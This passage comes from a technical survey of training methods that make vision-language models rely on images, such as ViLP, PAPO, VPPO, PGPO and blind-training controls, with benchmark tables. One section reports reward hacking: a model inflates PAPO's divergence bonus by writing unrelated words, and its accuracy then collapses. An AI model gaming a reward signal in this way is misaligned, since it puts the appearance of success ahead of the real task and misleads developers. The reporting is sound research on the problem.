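Luo and colleagues follow this design in ViLP but pair each of the 300 questions with three images, one that fits the conventional answer and two that require unusual answers. For a question about the tall animal with the longest neck, the conventional answer is a giraffe, while the other pictures show an elephant and a camel with very long necks. The text alone must strongly favour the conventional answer and make the other two very unlikely. Pictures that fit the unusual answers are rare, so the researchers used image generators, sometimes making hundreds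 of attempts before an image matched the question.

The design worked as intended when GPT-4o received only the text. With the misleading sentence included, it got none of the unusual answers right but guessed nearly all the conventional ones. Without that sentence, it got 0.2% of the unusual answers and 71% of the conventional ones right. A correct answer about an unusual picture is therefore strong evidence that the model used the image, and scores on these pictures need almost no correction for guessing.

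ViLP isolates the relevant part of the image less precisely, because its three pictures for a question can differ in setting, style and composition as well as in the key object. The standard score also counts each unusual picture separately. Requiring correct answers to all three pictures would be stricter and would catch a model that had learned to avoid conventional answers whenever a picture looked strange.

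### Choosing a test for a model trained on corrupted images

Blank and blurred images are poor tests for a model trained with corrupted images as rejected examples. The image-pair loss trains the model to make the correct answer less likely when the image is damaged. If accuracy falls on damaged test images, the model may only be detecting the damage, as it did in training.

Ahmed and colleagues show that a familiar test can be badly misleading. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about valid images and to decline when the image was blank or wrong, but varied the kinds of images each copy was trained on. The table gives the share of cases in which each copy answered as if the image supported the question.

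| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same domain | Wrong image, different domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% |
| Valid only | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| Valid and blank | 0% | 92% | 92% |
| Valid and wrong, same domain | 62% | 25% | 5% |
| Valid, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17% | 1% |

The copy trained with blank images passed the blank-image test perfectly but still answered questions about 92% of the wrong images. Part of the rise from the original model's rates probably comes from learning to give short, direct answers, since an instruction to answer directly raised the original model's overall rate from 45% to 90%. Unlike this training, the image-pair loss does not teach models to decline, but in both cases success on one kind of bad image may not carry over to another.

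The most suitable test therefore uses pairs of images that differ in one fact, asks the same question about both, and scores pair accuracy. Neither image is damaged, so detecting blur or a missing region doesn't help the model. The two images should also come from the same process, so that neither looks edited. Ye and colleagues drew both plots in each pair with the same program and checked that simple classifiers could not tell the two versions apart.

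S-VCO and IC-VCO already train on matched pairs, so the test pairs for methods like these should come from a different source and change different kinds of facts. For example, IC-VCO's training edits rarely alter the relation between two objects, so pairs that do would test whether its training generalises.

Evaluators should run the same test on the original model and on a copy trained with ordinary DPO. If both trained models improve equally on the original's hallucination scores but only the one trained on image pairs improves in pair accuracy, training on image pairs has probably made its answers depend more on the picture. Swapping in another ordinary photograph is an easier second check, provided someone confirms that the old answer is wrong for the new picture.

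## Reinforcement learning with masked or missing images

### Rewards for a correct final answer

Many questions about diagrams and charts have a short answer that a program can check, so developers also train vision-language models by reinforcement learning on that check alone, without preference pairs. The model writes several responses to each question, usually including its reasoning, and the program compares each final answer with the correct one.

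The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If the model writes a group of $G$ answers and answer $i$ earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose two of five answers are right. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.22 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.82. Training makes every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. It limits the size of each update and usually adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If all five answers are right, or all five wrong, every advantage is zero and correctness provides no training signal. DAPO, a popular variant, skips such questions and drops the penalty.

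The reward depends only on the final answer. A model that outputs "sphere" for an ordinary football earns the same reward whether or not it used the picture. All tokens in an answer also share the same advantage, so a word like "therefore" gets as much credit as the angle read from the diagram.

### A bonus for depending on the picture

One response is to add a term to the training objective that compares the real image with a masked copy. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced this method, PAPO, in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* after examining a model's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on ViRL39K, a collection of about 39,000 problems with checkable answers, and classified 200 of the model's wrong answers by hand. In 67% of them, the model had misread the image, for example by assigning a length to the wrong side of a triangle. The written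 reasoning cannot show whether the model failed to perceive a label or perceived it and overrode it.

PAPO first lets the model write its answers with the real image $m$. It then hides 60% of the image's patches at random to make a masked copy $m'$, and computes how probable the same answers would have been with that copy. The full objective, which training maximises, is

$$J_{\text{PAPO}} = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid m,q)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid m',q)\big] - \eta_1 H_{m} - \eta_2 H_{m'}$$

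As in V-DPO, the Kullback-Leibler term grows as the two sets of predictions become more different. Its weight is $\gamma$, usually 0.01 or 0.02. $H_m$ and $H_{m'}$ are the entropies of the predictions with each image, which measure how widely the model spreads its probability. The entropy terms are meant to keep training stable.

Unlike the image-pair loss, PAPO makes this comparison for all of the model's responses, whether correct or not. A misreading that depends heavily on the image therefore also earns the bonus, and only the ordinary reward counts against it.

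The paper estimates the divergence from the sampled answers as $r - \log r - 1$, where $r$ is the answer's probability with the real image divided by its probability with the masked one. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and rises as $r$ moves away from 1 in either direction. If an answer is already less likely with the real image than with the masked one, reducing its probability with the real image can therefore raise the estimate. The standard estimate uses the inverse of this ratio, and the printed definition of entropy is missing a minus sign. Anyone reimplementing PAPO should check the formulas against the code.

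The results below are average accuracies over nine scores from mathematical, logical and counting benchmarks.

| Model | Base algorithm | Without PAPO's terms | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | GRPO | 46.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DAPO | 52.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO | 55.0% | 63.2% |

The paper's headline figure, a relative gain of 17.5%, comes from the last row, but the DAPO model in that comparison had collapsed late in training. The other gains are between two and three points. For the 7B model trained with GRPO, about three-fifths of the total gain comes from a single counting test, on which accuracy rose from 74% to 90%. Counting depends on the image, so the method should improve it, but such a large gain on one test makes the average a poor guide to the other tasks. On We-Math,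 a mathematics benchmark, accuracy fell by a point. Wang, Guo and colleagues also repeated their manual classification and found 30.5% fewer perception errors.

The choice of corruption again matters. Random masking worked better than masking the most prominent objects, and hiding 60 to 80% of the patches worked best. A fully black image raised the 3B model's average by only 0.6 points. The researchers think a black image teaches the model to react to whether an image is present, regardless of its content.

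### How a model can game the bonus

The divergence has no upper limit, so a model can keep raising it after it stops improving at reading images. With $\gamma = 0.02$ and no entropy penalty, the 7B model began to write words unrelated to the question in the middle of its reasoning, and the ordinary reward then collapsed. Such words may raise the divergence if they are even less likely with the masked image than with the original.

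Larger models were more prone to this collapse, as were runs with a higher $\gamma$ or a fully masked image. As training broke down, more of the updates reached their size limit, and entropy rose with both the real and the masked image. Wang, Guo and colleagues therefore penalise both entropies to discourage the model from scattering its predictions. With this penalty, the 7B model reached an average of 61.7%. Penalising only the entropy with the real image gave 61.1%, and a stronger pull towards the reference model gave 60.4%. Penalising only the entropy with the masked image delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

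The entropy penalties could not prevent collapse at $\gamma = 0.04$, where the 3B model's average fell to 34%. They also do not fix the underlying mismatch, since a model can be confident and depend strongly on the image but still be wrong about it.

### Credit for the words that depend on the image

The same comparison can decide which words receive credit, without adding a bonus to the objective. At each position $t$, it measures how far the prediction for the next token changes when the image is corrupted:

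$$S_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid m,q,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid m',q,y_{<t})\big]$$

In *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) calculated this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems that rely on their diagrams. Most tokens scored close to zero. The high-scoring tokens were mainly numbers, geometric terms and connectives such as "since". Connectives don't describe anything in the picture, but the picture can determine which step of the argument comes next.

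Their method, VPPO, updates the model using only the 40% of tokens with the highest scores in each answer. It also multiplies each answer's advantage by a factor that starts at 0.9 and rises with the answer's average score. The factor applies to negative advantages too, so a wrong answer that depended on the image incurs a larger penalty than a wrong guess.

VPPO raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from DAPO's 55.0% to 57.5% at 7B, and from 63.5% to 64.6% at 32B. Selecting tokens by their dependence on the image explains most of the 7B gain, since it reached 57.1% by itself. Updating a random 40% of tokens gave 54.8%, and updating the 20% the model was least certain about gave 56.0%, so dependence on the image seems to be a useful criterion. Selecting the top 40% worked best, which is surprising because, if only a few tokens depend strongly on the image, many of those selected hardly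 depend on it at all.

PGPO replaces the hard cut-off with a sliding weight. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, compare predictions with and without the image, compress the scores with a logarithm, and rescale them so that the lowest in each answer is 0 and the highest is 1. Writing $I_t$ for the rescaled score, and leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the weight is

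$$w_t = \begin{cases} I_t/\tau & \text{if } I_t < \tau \\ 1 + \beta\,\dfrac{I_t-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } I_t \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

with $\tau = 0.4$ and $\beta = 2$. The method then scales the weights so that they average 1, and multiplies each token's advantage by its weight. Four tokens with scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 start with weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 3, which become 0, 0.44, 0.89 and 2.67 after scaling. If the answer's advantage is 1.22, the last token receives 3.26 and the first receives nothing.

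Because the rescaling makes scores relative to the rest of the answer, an answer written almost entirely from the language prior still has a token with the maximum score, and that token gets the largest share of the credit. VPPO's selection has the same weakness, although its adjustment for the whole answer partly offsets it.

Ye, Li and colleagues trained all these methods in one setup. The table gives average accuracy over their reasoning benchmarks.

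| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| GRPO | 43.8% | 50.9% |
| DAPO | 43.8% | 52.7% |
| PAPO | 45.2% | 53.6% |
| VPPO | 45.3% | 54.1% |
| PGPO | 46.0% | 54.7% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produces most of the improvement, and the comparison with a corrupted or missing image adds about two points at best. Ye, Li and colleagues found that PAPO leads DAPO by 0.9 points at 7B, compared with 8.2 in PAPO's own paper, because they used the best DAPO checkpoint from before its training collapsed. The lead is only 0.3 points in Huang and colleagues' results, which include an entropy penalty for DAPO. The differences between PAPO, VPPO and PGPO are small enough that another set of training runs could change their order.

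PGPO needs about 10% more training time than DAPO, but giving DAPO the same extra time hardly helped. In a separate test with image captions, words for real objects had a higher average $S_t$ than words for invented ones. This fits the idea that invented objects come mainly from the prior, so the score is somewhat related to accuracy as well as to sensitivity.

### Training on questions without their images

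These benchmark gains don't show that the models learned from the training images. *Same Reward, Different Skills*, by the Ye and colleagues who built the coordinate pairs (not the PGPO group), tests this with blind training. The model trains on image questions with the images removed or replaced by a blank canvas, and is then evaluated with real images.

They trained four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO for 100 steps on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and kept the image encoder frozen. The versions differed only in what accompanied each question: the diagram, a caption of it written without knowledge of the question, a gray canvas, or nothing. Each figure below is the gain over the untrained model under the same test condition, averaged over three runs.

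| Training input | Gain with real test images | Share of the real-image gain | Gain with gray test images | Gain with no test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 23.8 points | 1 | 1.9 points | 3.6 points |
| Caption | 17.1 points | 0.72 | 2.4 points | 3.7 points |
| No image | 13.7 points | 0.57 | 1.5 points | 4.4 points |
| Gray canvas | 12.5 points | 0.52 | 1.4 points | 3.2 points |

The models trained without images recovered just over half of the gain. At 7B, with one run of each kind, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 48.3% with real images and to 42.8% with gray ones. Training with gray images recovered 78% of the gain at this size, with a 95% interval from 64% to 92%.

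Learning to state answers in a form that the checking program could read explains only part of the result. On the 497 of 601 test questions for which the untrained 3B model already gave a readable answer, blind training still recovered 51 to 54% of the gain.

### Needing an image without learning from it

The last two columns show that the blind-trained models need the image at test time, even though they learned nothing from images during blind training. This is possible because solving a geometry problem takes at least two abilities, reading the diagram and working out the answer from what it contains. Suppose a model reads the diagram correctly 60% of the time and solves the problem in 30% of those cases, which gives an accuracy of 18%. If blind training raises the second figure to 50%, accuracy rises to 30% with no change in how well the model reads diagrams. Without the diagram, accuracy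 drops because the model lacks information it needs to solve the problem.

These percentages are invented, but they are close to the 3B model's real accuracies of 17.5% before training and 30% after training on gray canvases. Blind training can reinforce problem solving because the model sometimes reaches the right answer from the question's text or by luck, and is rewarded for it. Ye and colleagues also cite earlier work in which some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. Both models they trained are Qwen models, so blind training could recover a smaller share in other model families.

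To find out which visual abilities had changed, they tested the 3B models on pairs of images that differ in one fact, counting a pair only if both answers were right. When an arrow marked the point to read, training with real images raised accuracy by 14.3 points and training with gray canvases raised it by 13.8. When the question only named the point, so that the model had to find it, real images raised accuracy by 1.8 points, which is statistically equivalent to no change, and gray canvases lowered it by 2.8. The 7B model learned a little from the diagrams. Its accuracy when the point was only named rose by 3.5 points with real images, while the 1.2-point change with gray canvases could be chance.

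### When grounding declines

Training with images can even weaken grounding. In two longer runs, Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model on Geometry3K with real images for 400 steps. Benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to 43.6% in one run and 45.3% in the other. Accuracy on pairs with a named point rose slightly at first, then fell to 40.7% and 41.3%, below the untrained model's 45.5%.

Benchmark accuracy had peaked at step 200, at 48.3% and 49.6%. The named-point scores were then still within a point of where they started, so a developer who kept the checkpoint with the best benchmark score would have avoided most of the loss. These runs also differed from the 100-step ones in that the image encoder was trainable, the data were unfiltered and the reward included a part for format. The experiment shows that this training recipe weakened grounding, but not which part of it was responsible.

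Three blind-trained models made mostly the same errors. Each failed between 45 and 51 of the 600 named-point pairs that the original model had solved, and all three failed 39 of the same pairs. All three got 40 questions in those pairs wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer to 39 of them. A common error was answering 1 when the correct coordinate was −1. At least one model trained with real images gave the same wrong answer in 29 of those cases, so the training images can't be the cause.

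### Tasks that cannot be solved without the image

Ye and colleagues conclude that the training task must make the image necessary. It must also be learnable, because a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong provides no contrast within a group. If each answer has a probability $p$ of being right, a group of $G$ answers contains both outcomes with probability

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

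With five answers, this is 94% when $p$ is 0.5 and only 1.5% when $p$ is 0.003.

Their tasks use pairs of plots like the pair in which K8 moves. The question doesn't name the target point, so the model must first find it, which they call discovery, and then read its position. In some pairs, the change makes a different point the target. A companion question asks for the target's label. Together, the two kinds of question give 2,880 training prompts on plots of 8 or 12 points. Without the images, the 7B model answered correctly in 133 of 46,080 attempts (0.3%) before training.

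They trained the 7B model with ordinary GRPO, rewarding correct answers and the right format, and tested it on new plots with 20 points, more than any plot in training. Discovery accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. With gray test images it was zero, partly because the model always answered 0 when given a gray canvas, and 0 was never a correct coordinate. A default answer that matched some plots would have scored a few percent.

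After 30 steps, discovery had risen by an average of 32.1 points over four runs with real images and fallen by an average of 3.3 points over four runs with gray canvases. This difference is less surprising than it looks, because the models trained on gray canvases produced almost no correct answers to learn from. At the first step, only 2 to 5% of their groups of answers to discovery questions contained both right and wrong answers, compared with 58 to 67% for the models trained on real images.

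A further experiment removes that difficulty by keeping the real images and adding a caption of each plot to the prompt. The caption alone was enough to answer 58% of discovery questions on the plots with 8 points and 44.5% on those with 12. Models trained with captions earned as much reward as the others, reaching 97 to 99% correct in training. Yet with the image alone, their discovery accuracy on 20-point plots rose by only 12.0 percentage points, compared with 32.3 in the matching runs without captions. The captions gave the models an easier way to earn reward than using the images. This is the strongest evidence in the study that access to images is not enough to make a model learn from them.

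The ability carried over to related tasks. Accuracy on the older named-point pairs rose from 76.8% to 94.8%, although the model had never trained on them. The ability carried over much less to other kinds of picture, with accuracy changing by at most 5.3 points on separate sets of marked plots and tables, though the tables left almost no room for improvement. Ye and colleagues have not yet tried the approach on photographs.

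Training only on constructed plots also reduced performance elsewhere, as a comparison of data mixtures shows. Each row is a single 30-step run, and the data other than constructed plots comes from ViRL39K.

| Share of constructed plots | Change in discovery, 20-point plots | Accuracy on other ViRL39K questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | none | 50.9% |
| None | −1.0 points | 54.8% |
| One third | +27.5 points | 51.9% |
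| Two thirds | +27.0 points | 52.2% |
| All | +33.0 points | 41.9% |

Training on a mixture in which one third of the examples were constructed plots produced more than four-fifths of the discovery gain. Ordinary accuracy stayed at its level before training, without most of the improvement that ViRL39K alone would have produced. The drop in the last row was mostly in multiple-choice questions, a format that the constructed plots never use.

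### Better seeing or better use of what is seen

The image encoder was frozen during training on constructed plots, so a given plot produced the same visual tokens before and after. The model's improvement at finding the target must therefore have come from the language model learning to use information that was already in those tokens.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B in four simulated environments where the model acts over several turns. In FrozenLake, for example, it must cross a grid without falling into holes, and its success rate rose from 16% to 78%. Its accuracy on separate questions about still pictures from each environment, such as how many holes a map has, also rose by up to about 11 points. Supervised training on 2,400 expert runs per environment brought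 no such improvement.

The researchers then trained small classifiers to extract the answers from the model's activations. In FrozenLake, the classifiers' accuracy stayed between 66% and 69% on the encoder's output but rose from 81% to 92% on a middle layer of the language model. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it stayed between 21% and 24% on the encoder's output and rose from 48% to 64% on the middle layer. The researchers acknowledge that flat accuracy does not prove that the encoder stayed the same. A small classifier may miss information that a large language model can use.

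Greater attention to the image may be part of the explanation. Average attention to an image token, relative to the average over all tokens, rose from 0.340 to 0.358 during training. To test whether such a shift could matter, the researchers added a constant to the untrained model's attention to image tokens in the later layers. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 33.9% in FrozenLake and by one to three points in the other environments. Adding the constant to text tokens instead lowered accuracy or left it unchanged. More attention to the image can therefore help, but the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning works mainly this way. The attention shift in training was only about 5%, and the researchers chose the constant by searching for the value that worked best.

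The two studies seem to disagree about how much ordinary reinforcement learning helps. Training on geometry problems barely helped Ye and colleagues' 3B model find a named point, whereas training in the four environments made a model of the same size better at answering questions about pictures. This may be because a geometry problem can often be solved partly from its text, while a model that can't see where the holes are will rarely cross the grid. If so, the environments already required the model to use the image, as Ye and colleagues' plots were designed to do. A blind-training control in each environment would test this, but Zhang, Liao and colleagues compare only with supervised training.

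### Changing the objective or changing the task

Methods based on masked or missing images are easy to adopt because they work with existing questions and the second set of predictions adds little computation to training. However, they measure how much the image changes the model's predictions, which is a poor measure of whether the image improves them. PAPO rewards the model for depending on a diagram even when the question's text states every length and the diagram isn't needed. VPPO and PGPO don't reward dependence directly, but they still favour the tokens most affected by the image, even when the image has misled the model.

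Tasks that require the image need no extra term, because an answer that ignores the image almost never earns the reward for correctness. Before training, Ye and colleagues estimated how much the image helps by measuring how much higher the model's success rate was with the image than without it. Unlike the divergence in PAPO, this difference counts only changes that make the answer right. Developers could use it to pick suitable questions from existing collections, although Ye and colleagues used it only to describe their data.

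The evidence that models learn from images is much stronger for the constructed tasks. Studies of these tasks include blind-trained controls and show a gain of more than 30 points on the intended skill, while the other methods add about two points on general benchmarks whose questions vary in how much they need the image. But this comparison favors the constructed tasks, because they train almost exactly the skill that the test measures, while the benchmarks cover a far wider range. No study here trains one model with both remedies on the same data. The two are compatible in principle, and PAPO's term might do less harm on questions that always need the image.

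Such tasks are harder to build from photographs than from plots. A program that draws a plot has every coordinate, so it can generate the question, the answer and the altered version together. For photographs, the edited pairs that Deng and colleagues made for preference training could be a starting point, because each edit is meant to change a known fact. The pairs would need short questions with checkable answers, and someone would have to confirm that a model cannot answer correctly without the picture.

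## Measured effects on hallucination and on dependence on the image

### Several losses on the same data

Published results for these methods mostly come from different data, models and benchmarks. In the best-controlled comparison, Deng and colleagues trained two open models with about seven billion parameters each, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and the stronger LLaVA-OneVision, using ordinary DPO and five other losses. They trained with each loss on two data sets, one in which a generator had made the second image of each pair and one with their own edited photographs. The table gives the average score across five benchmarks of hallucination and visual perception.

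| Training | Interleave, generated images | Interleave, edited images | OneVision, generated images | OneVision, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.14 | 59.14 | 62.46 | 62.46 |
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| V-DPO | 60.15 | 60.38 | 65.08 | 66.31 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| MDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
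| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

Ordinary DPO with edited images improves OneVision's average by 3.6 points. The leads over DPO are 0.16 points for MDPO, 0.23 for V-DPO, 0.26 for S-VCO and 0.74 for IC-VCO. Deng and colleagues report no repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise. The leads are larger on the weaker model, at 1.6 points for MDPO and 3.0 for IC-VCO.

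DPO is an unusually strong baseline here. It trains on both images of each pair, apparently using the correct answer for one image as the rejected answer for the other. As in SymMPO, preferring one answer's wording regardless of the image then doesn't help, so the response pairs already require the model to use the image. With the edited data, training also concentrates on the words the edit changed, for every method.

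The anchor may explain much of MDPO's lead over DPO on the weaker model. SymMPO, as run in this comparison, uses nearly the same response pairs as DPO but adds an anchor and a small penalty. With edited images, it beats DPO by 1.7 points, about as much as MDPO does. S-VCO, which has no anchor, leads DPO by 1.0 point, and IC-VCO with its anchors removed leads by about 0.75. Comparing images therefore seems to add about a point on the weaker model and less on OneVision.

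IC-VCO also had some advantages that the average scores don't show. Every method received supervised training before the preference stage, but IC-VCO's included extra examples with two images. The researchers chose IC-VCO's weights themselves but took most of the other methods' settings from the original papers, which used different models and data. The table also has no row for supervised training alone, so part of every method's gain over the untrained model may come from that training on correct answers.

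### Relations, damaged pictures and altered figures

The averages don't show a decline on AMBER's yes-or-no questions about relations, such as whether two objects are touching. With edited images, IC-VCO lowered accuracy on these questions from 74.5% to 70.5% for Interleave and from 76.0% to 74.0% for OneVision, while DPO raised it to 76.2% and 81.0%. Deng and colleagues suggest that IC-VCO's mixed results on relations may be due to the small number of relation edits in their data. But DPO raised accuracy with the same data, so the loss must also matter.

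The anchor is a plausible cause, since the three methods with one (MDPO, SymMPO and IC-VCO) scored lower on these questions than the three without one in all four combinations of model and data. On CRPE, a multiple-choice benchmark about relations, IC-VCO instead raised accuracy from 60.2% to 64.9% and from 65.3% to 72.5%. A shift in how often the models answer "yes" could explain the difference, since it would affect AMBER but not CRPE. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how often the models answered "yes" and the two benchmarks use different pictures.

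R-Bench contains questions about images with realistic damage, such as blur and noise, and about the clean originals. Every method improved both scores on Interleave. On OneVision, IC-VCO with edited images raised the two scores by 0.5 and 0.1 points, while every other method lowered both, by 0.9 to 3.5 points. Scores on clean images generally fell about as much as scores on damaged ones, so the decline looks like a general loss of ability rather than a new weakness to damage. DPO lowered scores by a similar amount, so the image comparison is probably not responsible.

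HallusionBench is a stricter test of whether answers follow the picture. One of its scores counts a question only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the figure, which is similar to the pair accuracy described earlier. For questions with two versions, random guessing would score a quarter.

| Training | Interleave, generated images | Interleave, edited images | OneVision, generated images | OneVision, edited images |
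|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 25.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 30.1% | 31.7% | 37.9% |
| S-VCO | 28.8% | 29.5% | 36.9% | 37.5% |
| SymMPO | 31.2% | 31.7% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| MDPO | 31.4% | 31.0% | 36.9% | 37.5% |
| IC-VCO | 31.6% | 33.1% | 36.3% | 36.0% |

All the methods improve this score, so preference training seems to make answers follow the figure more closely. With generated images, MDPO and S-VCO lead DPO on OneVision by about five points. Edited images raise DPO's score by six points, which eliminates that lead, and IC-VCO then falls slightly behind DPO. On Interleave, IC-VCO still leads by three points. For OneVision, training on closely matched images and answers seems to work about as well with ordinary response pairs as with a comparison across images.

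### Image-DPO and its control

Luo and colleagues ran the most informative control for corrupted images in particular, comparing Image-DPO with ordinary DPO on the same corrupted images. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ViLP's unusual pictures, with and without the misleading sentence, and its score on MM-Vet, a general test with free-form answers.

| Training | ViLP, with the sentence | ViLP, without it | MM-Vet |
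|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 37.7% | 31.1 |
| DPO, clean images | 31.3% | 37.8% | not reported |
| DPO, corrupted images | 31.0% | 37.5% | 30.3 |
| Image-DPO | 34.2% | 39.3% | 32.3 |

The control improved neither accuracy without the misleading sentence nor the MM-Vet score, which again favours the comparison across images. But without the sentence, Image-DPO answered only about 11 more of the 600 questions correctly than the control did. HA-DPO, an earlier method that uses response pairs and different data, scored 33.0% with the sentence and 38.5% without it, close to Image-DPO in both cases.

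After Image-DPO training, accuracy on ViLP's conventional pictures also rose, from 71.3% to 75.0% with the sentence and from 65.7% to 68.0% without it. This suggests that the gains on unusual pictures didn't come from the model learning to avoid conventional answers.

In NaturalBench, a model answers the same question about two photographs for which the correct answers differ. The share of questions answered correctly for both photographs rose from 37.7% to 39.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 39.6% to 42.7% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 44.6% to 46.5% for Cambrian-8B. Because this is a form of pair accuracy, the gains suggest slightly greater dependence on the image. Luo and colleagues did not report NaturalBench scores for ordinary DPO or for the control, so the results don't show whether the image comparison was necessary for the gains.

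### Tests that centre on vision

Wu and colleagues tested S-VCO on three vision-focused benchmarks. CVBench covers counting, depth and spatial relations, MMVP uses pairs of pictures that a common image encoder barely distinguishes, and RealWorldQA contains questions about everyday scenes. All the trained models in the table used the same matched image pairs.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B: CVBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B: MMVP | LLaVA-1.5-7B: RealWorldQA | Interleave: CVBench | Interleave: MMVP | Interleave: RealWorldQA |
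|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 56.0% | 35.3% | 67.6% | 69.0% | 57.5% |
| DPO | 63.2% | 55.0% | 42.1% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 57.9% |
| MDPO | 59.4% | 55.3% | 35.2% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 57.9% |
| S-VCO | 63.5% | 56.0% | 43.0% | 71.0% | 73.0% | 58.2% |

S-VCO has the best or joint best score in every column, but on LLaVA-1.5 it beats DPO by no more than one point on any of the three tests. On Interleave, its lead ranges from 0.3 to 2.2 points. The 8.6% average improvement that Wu and colleagues report for Interleave looks more favourable because more than half of it comes from two ratings of the same 96 MMHal-Bench answers.

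### What a lower hallucination rate means

Wang and colleagues' AMBER results for MDPO help distinguish better use of the image from shorter or more cautious answers. Bunny's coverage of the labelled objects fell from 75.6% to 67.4% with MDPO, but only to 74.1% with DPO. LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage changed little with MDPO (from 51.8% to 52.4%) and rose to 55.1% with DPO.

By a rough calculation from these averages, Bunny's descriptions included about 76 real objects and 8 invented ones for every 100 labelled objects before training, and about 67 real and 3.5 invented ones after MDPO. The number of invented objects fell by more than half, while the number of real ones fell by only about a ninth. Shorter descriptions could explain part of this difference, because invented objects tend to appear late in a caption. That explanation is weaker for LLaVA, whose descriptions included about two-fifths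 fewer invented objects after training but no fewer real ones.

On MMHal-Bench, about half of MDPO's lead over DPO for Bunny comes from questions with a false premise, such as one about an object that isn't in the picture. Bunny scored 0.83 out of six on these questions before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after MDPO. They are one of eight question types, which have equal weight in the overall score. Bunny's counting score was a point higher after MDPO than after DPO, but its score for attributes such as colour fell to 3.08, from 3.92 before training and 3.25 after DPO.

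A model can identify a false premise by checking the picture, but one that had become more likely to reject any premise would also do well on this type of question. If Bunny had started rejecting every premise, its scores on the other types should have fallen sharply, and they did not. A more direct test would ask the same questions about pictures in which the premise is true.

The evidence that models become more cautious is clearer for training on response pairs. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with ordinary DPO and with their variant, UE-DPO, which gives more weight to words for which the model makes poor use of the image. The share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 44.4% to 22.6% with DPO and 14.7% with UE-DPO. But accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no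 questions fell from 90.0% to 86.2% with DPO and 85.1% with UE-DPO. The researchers attribute such losses to the model becoming more cautious and answering "yes" less often, including when "yes" is correct.

Caution cannot explain all of the improvement. IC-VCO with edited images also raised accuracy on CRPE's multiple-choice questions about which objects are present, where a tendency to say "no" doesn't help. Accuracy rose from 92.0% to 94.2% on Interleave and from 94.5% to 96.8% on OneVision. These gains are much smaller than the drops in hallucination that MDPO and UE-DPO achieve in free-form descriptions. The most likely explanation is that the models use images somewhat better and have also become more selective about what they mention.

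### A warning from 2020

Researchers had already seen this problem in older question-answering models. Two methods, HINT and SCR, trained a model to respond more strongly to the parts of an image that people considered relevant. Both raised accuracy by eight or nine points on VQA-CPv2, a benchmark whose common answers differ between the training and test questions. For example, most bananas might be yellow in training but green in the test.

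In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with the wrong image regions marked as relevant, and then with random regions marked. The table gives the average test accuracy over five runs.

| Regions marked as relevant | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Chosen from human judgements | 48.2% | 49.1% |
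| The opposite of those judgements | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, changed on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The location of the evidence made no difference. Shrestha and colleagues also tried a penalty that pushed the model's score for every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. When they applied it to just 1% of the training examples, the model reached 48.9% without any information about relevant regions.

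They concluded that all these versions worked by weakening what the model had memorised about common answers. Training accuracy fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 78%, which supports this. On a standard benchmark where the common answers stay the same between training and testing, using the human-chosen regions lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Even with those regions, only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's depended most on one of the three most relevant parts of the image.

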